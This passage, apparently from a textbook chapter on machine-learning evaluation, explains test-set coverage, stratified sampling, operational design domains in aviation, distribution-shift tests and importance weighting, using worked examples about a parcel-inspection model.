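If 40% of the parcels in the depots pass under poor light, a miniature test set of 1,000 photographs contains 400 poorly lit ones. A test set with good coverage contains enough photographs from every depot, kind of wrapping and level of light, however rare. For good estimation, the company has to know each parcel's chance of selection, as it does when it draws parcels at random from a complete list of deliveries. No single draw will be a perfect miniature, but the estimates will be right on average. If the list omits parcels whose barcodes would not scan, even a larger draw can't include them.

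### Rare and dangerous cases

A test set that mirrors the population in miniature contains few rare cases, even when those cases matter most. Suppose a company uses a model to find leaking parcels in photographs, and one parcel in 2,000 is leaking a chemical. A random test set of 1,000 photographs has a 61% chance of containing no leaking parcel (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). To measure how well the model finds leaks, the company needs perhaps 100 examples, 200 times as many as a random set of that size would contain on average.

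Stratified sampling resolves the conflict. The company divides the parcels into strata and draws a random sample from each, taking more from the rare stratum than its share of all parcels.

| Stratum | Share of all parcels | Test photographs | Right outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 0.05% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Other | 99.95% | 900 | 792 | 88% |

The plain average over these 1,000 photographs is 86.2%, which describes no depot. To estimate accuracy in operation, the company weights each stratum by its share of all parcels:

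0.0005 × 70% + 0.9995 × 88% = 87.99%

Oversampling leaks leaves 900 ordinary photographs instead of 1,000, which raises the margin of error on the overall figure only slightly, from about 2.0 to 2.1 points. It also lets the company estimate that the model handles 70% of leaks correctly, with a margin of error of 9 points.

Overall accuracy is useless for judging the danger from leaks, because it would fall by less than 0.04 points if the model missed every one. The company therefore needs a separate requirement for leaks and a good estimate of how common they are. If the company handles 10,000 parcels a day and one in 2,000 leaks, the model misses an average of 1.5 leaks a day. If one in 500 leaks, it misses 6 a day, while overall accuracy stays at 88%.

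Weighting can correct for having too many or too few cases in a stratum, but not for cases that differ from those in real operation. If staff produced the 100 examples by pouring water over empty boxes, the 70% figure applies to boxes wetted that way and may not hold for boxes handled in practice.

### Writing down the operating conditions

Before anyone can check coverage or proportions, someone has to list the conditions. An operational design domain (ODD) does this with a set of parameters and the permitted values of each. A comparison of proportions also requires the expected frequencies. The parcel company's ODD might begin like this:

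| Parameter | Permitted values | Expected frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Light at the belt | 50 to 1,000 lux | 40% of parcels below 200 lux |
| Longest side | 10 to 120 cm | 5% above 80 cm |
| Wrapping | Carton, plastic bag, envelope | 70%, 20%, 10% |
| Belt speed | 0.5 to 2 m/s | Half above 1.5 m/s |

The company must then exclude combinations that cannot occur. For example, it accepts no envelope longer than 40 cm, and the depots slow the belt to 1 m/s for parcels over 80 cm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows for such dependent ranges in its concept paper on machine learning guidance (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper also suggests parameters for the sensor, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or blur from vibration.

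In aviation, a model's ODD can be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates. For example, developers might exclude weather that the model handles badly. The system must then detect when conditions fall outside the model's ODD. If the parcel company removed poorly lit photographs from its ODD, the model's accuracy would rise from 82% to 90%, but 40% of the parcels would still arrive in poor light and need another kind of inspection. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving a model's ODD from assumptions about the whole system.

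For a model that works on images, the limits are often easier to state for the aircraft than for the picture. In 2023, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues released LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset for systems that find a runway in pictures from a forward-facing camera. They set limits on the aircraft's distance from the runway, its sideways and vertical angles to the ideal path, and its pitch, roll and yaw. They then used Google Earth Studio to generate images from positions within those limits, and added hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

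Simple geometry turns a limit on distance into a limit on image size. Suppose a system must work from 3 nautical miles (5,556 m) away, and its camera spreads 2,400 pixels over a 60° field of view. Near the centre of the picture, a runway 45 m wide then appears this wide:

2,400 / (2 × tan 30°) × 45 / 5,556 ≈ 17 pixels

At half a nautical mile, the runway is about 101 pixels wide in the image. An evaluator can compare this with the widths of the labelled runways in the test images. If none is narrower than 30 pixels, the test set contains no images taken from beyond about 1.7 nautical miles, regardless of its documentation. Runway width can't reveal a shortage of images with fog, glare or raindrops on the lens, so those conditions need their own parameters.

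### What the European aviation regulator asks

EASA wants test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but it gives no numerical thresholds. To check completeness, developers can divide each parameter's range into intervals. Every combination of intervals forms a box, and developers count the examples in each box.

EASA describes representative data as "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". The phrase in brackets suggests sampling in the proportions of the target population, although "uniformly" alone might suggest equal numbers throughout each range. EASA thus asks for both coverage of the input space and a match to the population's proportions. Developers can meet both demands by oversampling and weighting one test set, or by using two separate test sets.

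For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA names standard statistical tests of whether data fit a distribution. It warns that these may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. It also tells developers to set requirements for the checking method before choosing one, so that they don't pick a method just because their data would pass.

In safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training or validation data. This rule alone is a weak safeguard, because two consecutive frames from the same landing are different data points but almost identical images. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data used for conditions such as the edge of an aircraft's flight limits.

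Methods for assessing completeness and representativeness are immature. For EASA's *MLEAP Final report* (2024), a consortium led by industry and testing organisations tested methods on air traffic speech, photographs of aircraft damage and collision avoidance. The team had identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no method could isolate even a few of them. Experts had to interpret the results of every method, though the team still found the methods helpful for organising an assessment.

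The requirements may also change. Issue 02 is not definitive guidance, and EASA (2026) lists two later proposals: detailed specifications from November 2025, which respond to the EU AI Act, and a draft Issue 03 from June 2026.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the parcel company's full ODD has ten parameters and the company divides each into five levels. The number of combinations is:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

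At 10,000 parcels a day, the depots take more than two and a half years to handle that many parcels, and most of those parcels would repeat common combinations. Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage instead, in which every two values of different parameters appear together in at least one test case. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 25 pairs of values:

45 × 25 = 1,125

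One photograph has a value for each of the ten parameters, so it covers 45 of these pairs. A few dozen well-chosen photographs can cover all 1,125. EASA asks developers to cover all pairs of ODD parameters when they evaluate a model's performance.

Pairwise coverage guarantees that every pair of values appears in the test at least once, so the test will reveal if the model always fails on plastic bags in poor light. It may not reveal a failure that occurs only when the belt is also fast, because those three values may never appear together. There are 15,000 such triples, and 40 photographs with 120 triples each can cover at most 4,800.

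Learned models are also harder to test because they rarely fail every time. If the model is wrong on 30% of plastic bags in poor light, there is a 70% chance that a single photograph of one will not reveal the problem. To get 100 examples of every pair, the company needs at least 2,500 photographs (1,125 × 100 / 45), and more in practice. A random sample won't provide them, because if two conditions each occur independently in 1% of parcels, a random test set of 1,000 photographs has a 90% chance of not containing the pair.

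A pairwise test set does not predict overall accuracy, because it contains rare and common pairs in arbitrary proportions. The company has to weight the results by how often each pair occurs in operation or measure overall accuracy on a random sample.

### One parameter at a time

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (August 2026) ran such checks on test data from simulated encounters between two aircraft. The data came from earlier tests of two experimental neural networks, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. For each network, the team had 1.97 million rows, each describing one moment of an encounter.

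The team divided most parameters into 100 intervals, or bins. Bin coverage is the share of bins with at least one row. To compare proportions, the team chose a target distribution for every parameter. With pᵢ as the target share of bin i, qᵢ as its share in the data and n as the number of rows, the three measures are:

chi-squared = n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

Cramér's V = √(chi-squared / n)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

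All three measures are zero if the data match the target exactly. In the parcel test set, 10% of the photographs are poorly lit, but the target is 40%. This gives a KL divergence of 0.31 and a V of 0.61. On the study's scales, which are engineering conventions rather than official limits, the divergence counts as "poor" (0.30 to 0.50) and V as "fail" (0.40 or more).

Chi-squared is the usual basis for a significance test, and EASA names it as an option. In this study it rejected every parameter, because with so many rows even trivial differences are statistically significant. For example, if the target is 50/50 and 1.97 million rows are split 50.2/49.8, chi-squared is about 32, well above the 3.84 needed for rejection at the 5% level, although Cramér's V is only 0.004. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but many of these are successive moments of the same encounter.

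Stefani and colleagues therefore relied on the other measures. The table shows six of the eight parameters.

| Parameter | Bin coverage | KL divergence | V as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (climb/descend) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
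| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

A test set can have rows in most bins and still not be representative. For relative altitude, 90% of the bins contain rows, but most rows are within 500 feet of zero, while the target range extends to 2,800 feet in either direction.

The two measures seem to disagree about altitude, which fails on KL divergence but gets a "good" on V. The team attributes this to KL divergence reacting strongly to empty bins. That can't explain the result for bearing, where about one bin in a hundred is empty and adds less than 0.1 to a divergence of 1.12. The calculation of V is a more likely cause. For small mismatches, KL divergence is roughly V²/2, so the distance to the other aircraft should have a V of about 0.22, ten times the published figure. The study's discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom,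 a step missing from the formula above. With 100 bins, that division makes V smaller by a factor of √99, or about 10. Without it, V for relative altitude is about 1.7, a clear "fail" that agrees with the KL divergence result.

The results also depend on the target distributions. Stefani and colleagues recommend basing these on real operating data, or failing that on reference simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order, but they used assumptions for this demonstration. The excellent match for time to closest approach is nearly automatic, because a simulation that records rows at a fixed rate produces about equal numbers for every second. Altitude fails partly because its target is probably too broad, since realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences, as the team acknowledges.

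Even with perfect targets, checking one parameter at a time can miss large gaps. Suppose half of all parcels pass through North and half through South, and each depot has poor light half the time. A test set with 500 poorly lit photographs from North and 500 well-lit ones from South has the right share of each depot and each kind of light, so its KL divergence is zero for both parameters. Yet it contains no well-lit photographs from North or poorly lit ones from South.

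### Grids and frequencies

A companion paper by the same group measures combinations directly. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divided the ODD of the climb-or-descend network into a grid. With all five input variables, the grid has 55,296,000 cells. The team dropped the network's previous advice and held the other aircraft's vertical rate constant, which left 100 bins for altitude, 32 for the aircraft's own vertical rate and 60 for time:

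100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells

It then removed cells that cannot lead to a collision. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and two aircraft count as dangerously close within 100 feet of altitude. With 10 seconds left, the largest relevant difference in altitude is therefore:

100 + 3,200 × 10/60 ≈ 633 feet

The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells, and the 1.97 million rows covered 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. Similar data had filled 64% to 100% of the bins when each parameter was checked separately. The low figure is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage. The result is useful in practice because it lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test encounters.

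The removals need as much scrutiny as the coverage figure. The 633-foot limit applies only if the other aircraft flies level; if it can also climb or descend at the maximum rate, the limit rises to about 1,167 feet. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart means that the test cannot detect a network that turns them back towards each other. A cell counts as covered after a single row, whether or not the network handled the condition correctly. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient.

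A grid gives every combination of conditions the same weight, whether it occurs daily or once a decade. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that results from such a test cannot support a claim like "99.9% accurate". In the paper's example, a model scores 94% on a test set of mostly cats and 86% on one of mostly dogs. The parcel model's accuracy similarly depends on the mix of lighting.

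Wiesbrock addresses this by adding probabilities to the ODD. Experts cannot realistically estimate the probability of every combination, so they state only how common each value is and how some parameters depend on others, such as regional railway lines having tighter curves than high-speed lines. An algorithm then computes a full set of probabilities that fits these statements, and testers use it to draw cases. They keep subdividing the conditions into classes until the model should be equally likely to fail on any case within a class.

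He demonstrates the modelling for automatic trains and reports that, in earlier experiments, even rough probabilities gave better results than combinatorial selection. But test cases drawn by frequency will include few rare dangers, just like the random parcels that contained no leaks. The two proposals work better together, because the grid identifies strata that need examples and the probabilities supply the weights for turning the results into a forecast. An error in the probabilities distorts the forecast but does not affect the accuracy within each stratum.

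### Test cases as new as future ones

A test set can have the right conditions in the right proportions and still be too easy if the model was trained on the same people, places or objects. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise developers to decide what will be new to the model in operation and keep exactly that out of training.

| What will be new in operation | What to hold out of training |
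|---|---|
| The parcel | Every photograph of the test parcels |
| The depot | Every photograph from the test depots |
| The date | Everything after a cutoff date |
| The depot and the date | Both test depots and later dates |

If five cameras photograph each parcel and the developers split the photographs at random, most test parcels will also appear in the training data. The same problem arises with two eyes of one patient, the near-duplicate forms in RVL-CDIP and the overlapping readings from the silver mine. Repeating a random split many times gives a steadier average, but that average still doesn't measure how well the model performs on new cases.

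The choice of split also determines how many independent cases the test contains. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. For a claim about new people, these count as 30 independent cases. This count is cautious because it assumes that each person's recordings are all alike. If they vary, the recordings are equivalent to more than 30 independent ones.

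The number of sites is usually smaller still. Suppose the company holds out each of its five depots in turn, and the model's accuracies are 92%, 90%, 88%, 84% and 76%. The average is 86%. As an estimate of the average across similar depots, it has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, even if each accuracy comes from thousands of photographs. For the next single depot, the margin is about 19 points. More photographs from the same five depots would hardly narrow either margin. The wide margins are a reason to collect data from more sites, not to return to a random split, whose narrow margin would apply to depots already in the training data.

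A company that will use the model only in its existing depots shouldn't hold any of them out, because that would make the test harder than the real task. It should split by time instead, for example by training on photographs from April to September and testing on October to December. The training data may contain only what the developers could have known at the end of September. If customers have 30 days to report damage, many labels for September parcels are not final by then, so those parcels must stay out of the training data.

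Testing at a single cutoff covers only one season. In this example, the model is tested on winter data without having trained on any, whereas the model the company deploys next year will have trained on a winter. To reproduce that situation in a test, developers need records of two winters, one for training and one for testing. Testing at several cutoffs also shows how much the score varies from one period to another. No time split can include changes that have not happened yet, such as a new kind of packaging.

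### How language-model benchmarks choose their questions

Few language-model benchmarks come with a written description of their domain or expected frequencies. For *Measuring what Matters*, published in November 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 27% relied on convenience sampling, which means using items that are easy to obtain, such as questions from existing exams.

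Exam questions are attractive as test data because they come with tested answers, but exam writers chose them for another purpose. The review gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle the awkward numbers in an engineer's or accountant's work.

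With a convenience sample, nobody knows how likely each possible question was to be selected. A margin of error calculated from the number of questions then applies to a hypothetical supply of similar exam questions, not to the tasks users will bring. Weighting can correct the balance between topics if the benchmark has questions on all of them and someone knows how often each topic comes up in use. Bean and colleagues advise builders to define the range of tasks first and then sample from it. This is harder for a general assistant than for parcels, because no list of all future requests exists. A company can come closest by sampling from the requests its own users have already made.

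## Testing for mismatch and estimating its effect

A company can compare inputs from operation with its test set before anyone labels them. Suppose the parcel company runs its cameras for a day in every depot where the model will work and keeps 1,000 of the photographs, chosen at random. It wants to know whether these unlabelled photographs differ from the 1,000 labelled ones in its test set and, if so, how the difference will affect the model's 88% accuracy.

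Statisticians look for a difference between two samples with a two-sample test, which measures how far apart the samples are and converts the result into a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

### One feature at a time

The chi-squared test, which Stefani and colleagues used to compare aircraft data with a target, can also compare two samples if a feature has only a few categories. The test set contains 100 poorly lit photographs and the live set 400. If both came from the same mix, each would contain about 250 poorly lit and 750 well-lit photographs. The squared deviations from these counts, each divided by the expected count, add up to:

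2 × 150² / 250 + 2 × 150² / 750 = 240

This is far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

For numerical features such as brightness, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no categories. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with a value of at most z. The test finds the value of z at which the two samples differ most:

D = largest value of |F_test(z) − F_live(z)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a feature in two datasets. If 10% of the test photographs and 40% of the live ones have a brightness of 200 lux or less, D is at least 0.30. With 1,000 photographs in each set, any D above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

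### Many features at once

Single-feature tests miss differences in combinations, such as a test set whose poorly lit photographs all come from North and whose well-lit ones all come from South. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. The analyst chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical cases and approaches 0 as they become more different, then computes:

MMD² = average similarity within the test set + average similarity within the live set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

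If the test and live photographs come from the same distribution, a test photograph resembles the live photographs as much as it resembles other test photographs, and the measured difference between the sets is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the photographs between the two sets a few hundred times and counts how often the shuffled sets give a difference at least as large as the real one. The 2,000 photographs form about 2 million pairs, and ten times as many would form a hundred times as many pairs, so large samples require approximations.

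Another approach is to train a model to tell the two sources apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman and describe five steps:

1. Mark every test photograph with 0 and every live one with 1.
2. Shuffle them all and split them into two parts.
3. Train a classifier on one part to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other part.
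5. Check whether that accuracy is higher than coin flips would plausibly produce.

With 1,000 held-out photographs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant. If the two sets differ only in lighting, the best classifier labels every dim photograph "live" and every bright one "test". It is right on 40% of the live photographs and 90% of the test photographs, or 65% overall. Accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD value, and the photographs the classifier most confidently labels "live" give a clue to what has changed.

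*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) also uses the classifier's accuracy to bound the size of the shift. If no classifier can exceed 65%, the bound is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. The parcel model's accuracy can then differ by at most 30 points between the two sets, provided the relation between input and label has not changed. The actual difference is 6 points, so the bound is loose. The bound can also be too low if a poor classifier misses part of the shift.

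### How often the tests detect a change

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They altered one set of images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class, and recorded how often each test detected the change. The table shows detection rates by the number of images available from the altered set.

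| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall used the output probabilities of a model trained for the original task, which a company testing that model already has. The classifier test was weak on small samples, partly because it uses half of the images for training. The size of the change mattered as much as the method. With 100 images, the KS tests on output probabilities detected 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones. Even with 10,000 images, they missed almost half of the small changes.

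In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the earlier detection rates to within 3 to 5 points on average. They then tried the methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The table has no recorded outcomes, so the team invented labels and changed the labelling rule partway through. They ran every test on the features and labels together.

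The KS tests raised an alarm on every stretch of the table, whether or not the rule had changed. The team attributes this to columns that behave like identifiers, whose values differ between any two stretches. An approximate form of MMD did much better. For substantial rule changes, MMD raised an alarm on 80.4% of the changed stretches and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. The 3.2% may be slightly too low, because the team set the alarm threshold using some of the same unchanged stretches. No method reliably detected rule changes that altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

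### Significant differences and harmful ones

A p-value depends on the size of a difference and the number of cases, but not on how the difference affects the model. As in the aircraft data, large samples make even trivial differences significant. With a million photographs in each set, a rise in poorly lit parcels would be significant even if it lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.04 points. With only 50 live photographs to compare with the 1,000 test photographs, the KS gap has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. The test would therefore usually miss a rise in poorly lit parcels from 10% to 25%, even though that rise would lower accuracy by 3 points.

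A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference. Suppose a classifier can tell the two sources apart with 52% accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the test a 35% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 held-out cases and a 99% chance with 10,000. The company should decide what size of difference would matter and collect enough cases to detect it. Otherwise, a result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the sample was too small.

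Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many models does. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level, the risk of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value here must be below 0.1%. This makes real changes harder to detect. With 1,000 photographs in each set, the KS gap needed for significance rises from 0.06 to 0.09. Repeating a test also raises the risk, and a single uncorrected test run every day would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

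Some real differences between datasets do not make a model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of a circle around them and tested it on views from the other half. Their statistical tests detected the difference, but the classifier was no less accurate. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

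*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compares how well 15 existing detectors and a new one, CALD, distinguish harmful from harmless changes on 14 datasets. The tested models were TabPFN and TabICL, which are pre-trained to make predictions from tabular data. The team counted a change as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, as it did in seven datasets. They set every detector to raise false alarms on 5% of unchanged batches. The table shows the published results, averaged separately over the seven datasets with harmful changes and the seven with harmless ones.

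| Detector | Alarms on harmful changes | Alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth (uses the model's gradients) | 76% | 36% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

MMD detected nearly all the harmful changes because it raised an alarm at almost any change. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to keep its predictions correct on a set of familiar labelled cases while changing its predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict if the new batch resembles the familiar cases. Otherwise, the model can meet both, and an unusually low error on the familiar cases triggers the alarm.

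CALD with TabICL has the best combination in the table, but its lead over the simple probability check is modest, and CALD with TabPFN has no lead. The team also chose one of CALD's settings for each dataset using data known to have changed, which a company would not have, although it reports similar average detection with a fixed setting. The results also depend on where the boundary between harmful and harmless change is set. On a bank-marketing dataset, the change caused a loss of 4.4 points, so alarms there count as false in the table, but a company that can tolerate a loss of only 3 points would want them.

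Nguyen and colleagues explain that a detector that looks only at inputs can't be perfect, because it responds to any change in the inputs, including changes that don't affect how often the model is wrong. For example, if a new customer sends thousands of parcels in blue cartons, and the model handles blue cartons as well as brown ones, the photographs change a great deal but accuracy stays the same.

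A test can target harm directly if its null hypothesis is instead that the error rate has stayed within a chosen tolerance of its normal level. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this hypothesis. The parcel model's normal error rate is 12%, so a tolerance of 3 points puts the limit at 15%. An error rate of 18% is significantly above that limit if it comes from 180 errors in 1,000 live parcels, but not if it comes from 36 errors in 200. Counting errors requires labels from operation, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes as often late, expensive or unavailable.

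### Reweighting the test set

Without live labels, the company can still estimate the effect of a change if it is willing to make assumptions. Importance weighting counts each test case according to how much more common such cases are in operation:

w(x) = share of cases like x in operation / share of cases like x in the test set

Well-lit photographs get a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667, and poorly lit ones 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The model was right on 810 of the 900 well-lit test photographs and 70 of the 100 poorly lit ones, so its estimated accuracy in operation is:

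(0.667 × 810 + 4 × 70) / 1,000 = 82%

With many features, most combinations occur too rarely to calculate weights from counts, but the classifier from the two-sample test can supply the weights. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a photograph a probability s of being live, the photograph's weight is s / (1 − s). Of the 500 dim photographs in the two sets, 400 are live, so a good classifier gives each dim photograph s = 0.8, which makes its weight 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

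Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. *FOSSIL* (2025) gives a formula for the loss, which it links to Kish's work on surveys from 1965:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.667² + 100 × 4²) = 500

The 1,000 weighted photographs provide about as much information as 500 random ones from operation, which gives the 82% estimate a margin of error of 3.4 points. The true margin is nearly 4 points, because this calculation assumes that the model's results are equally variable in all conditions, but they vary more in poor light.

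Raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 is one remedy for unstable weights. Shimodaira proposed it in 2000 for training models, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes it. With a power of 0.5, the weights in the parcel estimate become 0.82 and 2. The effective sample size rises to 874, but the estimated accuracy is 85.7%, well above the correct 82%. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes another compromise, which changes the test distribution only as much as needed to match chosen statistics of the live data.

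Weights can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) simulates clinical trials whose participants resemble the wider population less and less. The effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with carefully calibrated weights. It fell only from 899 to 644 with weights from a simple model that missed the difference between the trial participants and the population, but the bias was four to seven times as large.

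Reweighting depends on two assumptions. First, every kind of live case must appear in the test set, because weights cannot make up for missing cases. If a classifier can separate test data from live data almost perfectly, the test set may contain nothing comparable to reweight. Second, the relation between input and label must be the same in both sets. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume this, and considers what happens when the mix of cases changes and the data become faulty at the same time. For example, if a dirty lens makes some live photographs dim, reweighting treats them as photographs taken in poor light, although the model may perform differently on the two kinds.

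### Estimating a new share of damaged parcels

If the share of each label has changed but the appearance of each class has not, the company can estimate the new shares from the model's own outputs. Suppose it tests a second model on 500 damaged and 500 intact parcels. The model flags 90% of the damaged parcels and 10% of the intact ones, which gives a precision of 0.90. In operation, it flags 26% of parcels. If π is the share of live parcels that are damaged, then:

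0.26 = 0.9 × π + 0.1 × (1 − π)

π = (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.20

So 20% of live parcels are damaged, not 26%. The precision in operation is:

0.9 × 0.20 / 0.26 = 0.69

About three in ten flagged parcels will be intact, compared with one in ten in the test. Accuracy stays at 90%, because the model is equally accurate on damaged and intact parcels.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of classes and prove that it approaches the right answer as the samples grow. After submitting the paper, they learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator since 1966. In their motivating example, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia when developers trained a model in August, and in January the model predicts pneumonia for 5%. The method requires three conditions:

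- Each class looks the same in operation as in the test set. An outbreak with unusual X-rays would violate this.
- Every class that occurs in operation also occurs in the test set.
- The model's outputs differ enough between classes. In mathematical terms, the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each output for each true class, must be invertible.

The third condition also affects the precision of the estimate. The parcel calculation divides any error in the 26% by 0.8, so an error of 2 percentage points becomes 2.5. If the model flagged 60% of damaged parcels and 40% of intact ones, the divisor would be 0.2 and the same error would become 10 points. The 90% and 10% are estimates too, and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives confidence regions that account for sampling error in both the confusion matrix and the live outputs.

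With a large sample, an impossible estimate means that the parcels' appearance has changed as well as the share that are damaged. For example, if the model flagged only 5% of live parcels, the formula would give a damaged share of −6%.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

The 26% has another possible explanation. Suppose the depots now receive fewer parcels of the kind the model flags, but a flagged parcel is as likely to be damaged as before. This is covariate shift rather than label shift. In the simplest case, where the photographs differ only in whether the model flags them, the precision is still 0.90 and 30.8% of live parcels are damaged. The live photographs are the same under both explanations, so they can't show whether the precision is 0.69 or 0.90.

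*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Without restrictions on the model, its accuracy in operation can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the test distribution and the live inputs, leave just one possible relation between input and label. To illustrate the argument with the torn wrappers, suppose that 5% of parcels have a torn wrapper around a sound box, and that the model correctly calls all of these intact.

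1. Accuracy in operation depends on the mix of inputs and on the correct label for each input.
2. An unlabelled batch contains inputs only, so the chance of drawing any particular batch depends only on the mix.
3. Imagine two companies with the same mix of parcels. One counts a torn wrapper as intact, as in the test set, and the other now counts it as damage.
4. Any method that uses the old test set, the model and the unlabelled batch receives the same information at both companies, so it must give the same estimate.
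5. The model's accuracy is 88% at the first company and 83% at the second. The estimate must be wrong by at least 2.5 points at one of them.

A larger batch doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the mix, which is the same at both companies. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that output a set of possible labels, including randomized methods. Telling the two companies apart requires either labels or an assumption that rules one of them out.

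A change in the labels often comes with a change in the inputs, which a test may detect. If the company redefines damage when it opens a new depot, the new belts will appear in the photographs. A test on the photographs may detect those belts, but it would miss a change in the definition alone. Pullu and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial data streams in which the labelling rule changes but the distribution of the features does not. Tests on one column at a time detected nothing in four of five families of streams, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the labels were generated. MMD detected the change in all five, but it had the labels as well as the features.

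### Predicting accuracy from confidence

Many recent methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Simply averaging the confidence usually gives too high a figure, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Garg and colleagues instead propose Average Thresholded Confidence:

1. Measure the model's error rate on the labelled test set, for example 12%.
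2. Find the confidence level below which 12% of the test photographs fall, say 0.70.
3. Count the share of live photographs below 0.70. If it is 18%, the predicted accuracy is 82%.

The share of photographs below the threshold has to match the share that the model gets wrong, but they don't have to be the same photographs. In the team's experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

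In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a tool that adjusts the confidence separately for each class and averages several estimates. They tested it on two sets of everyday images and on skin lesions, with 197 kinds of shift in total. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Estimated measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
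|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

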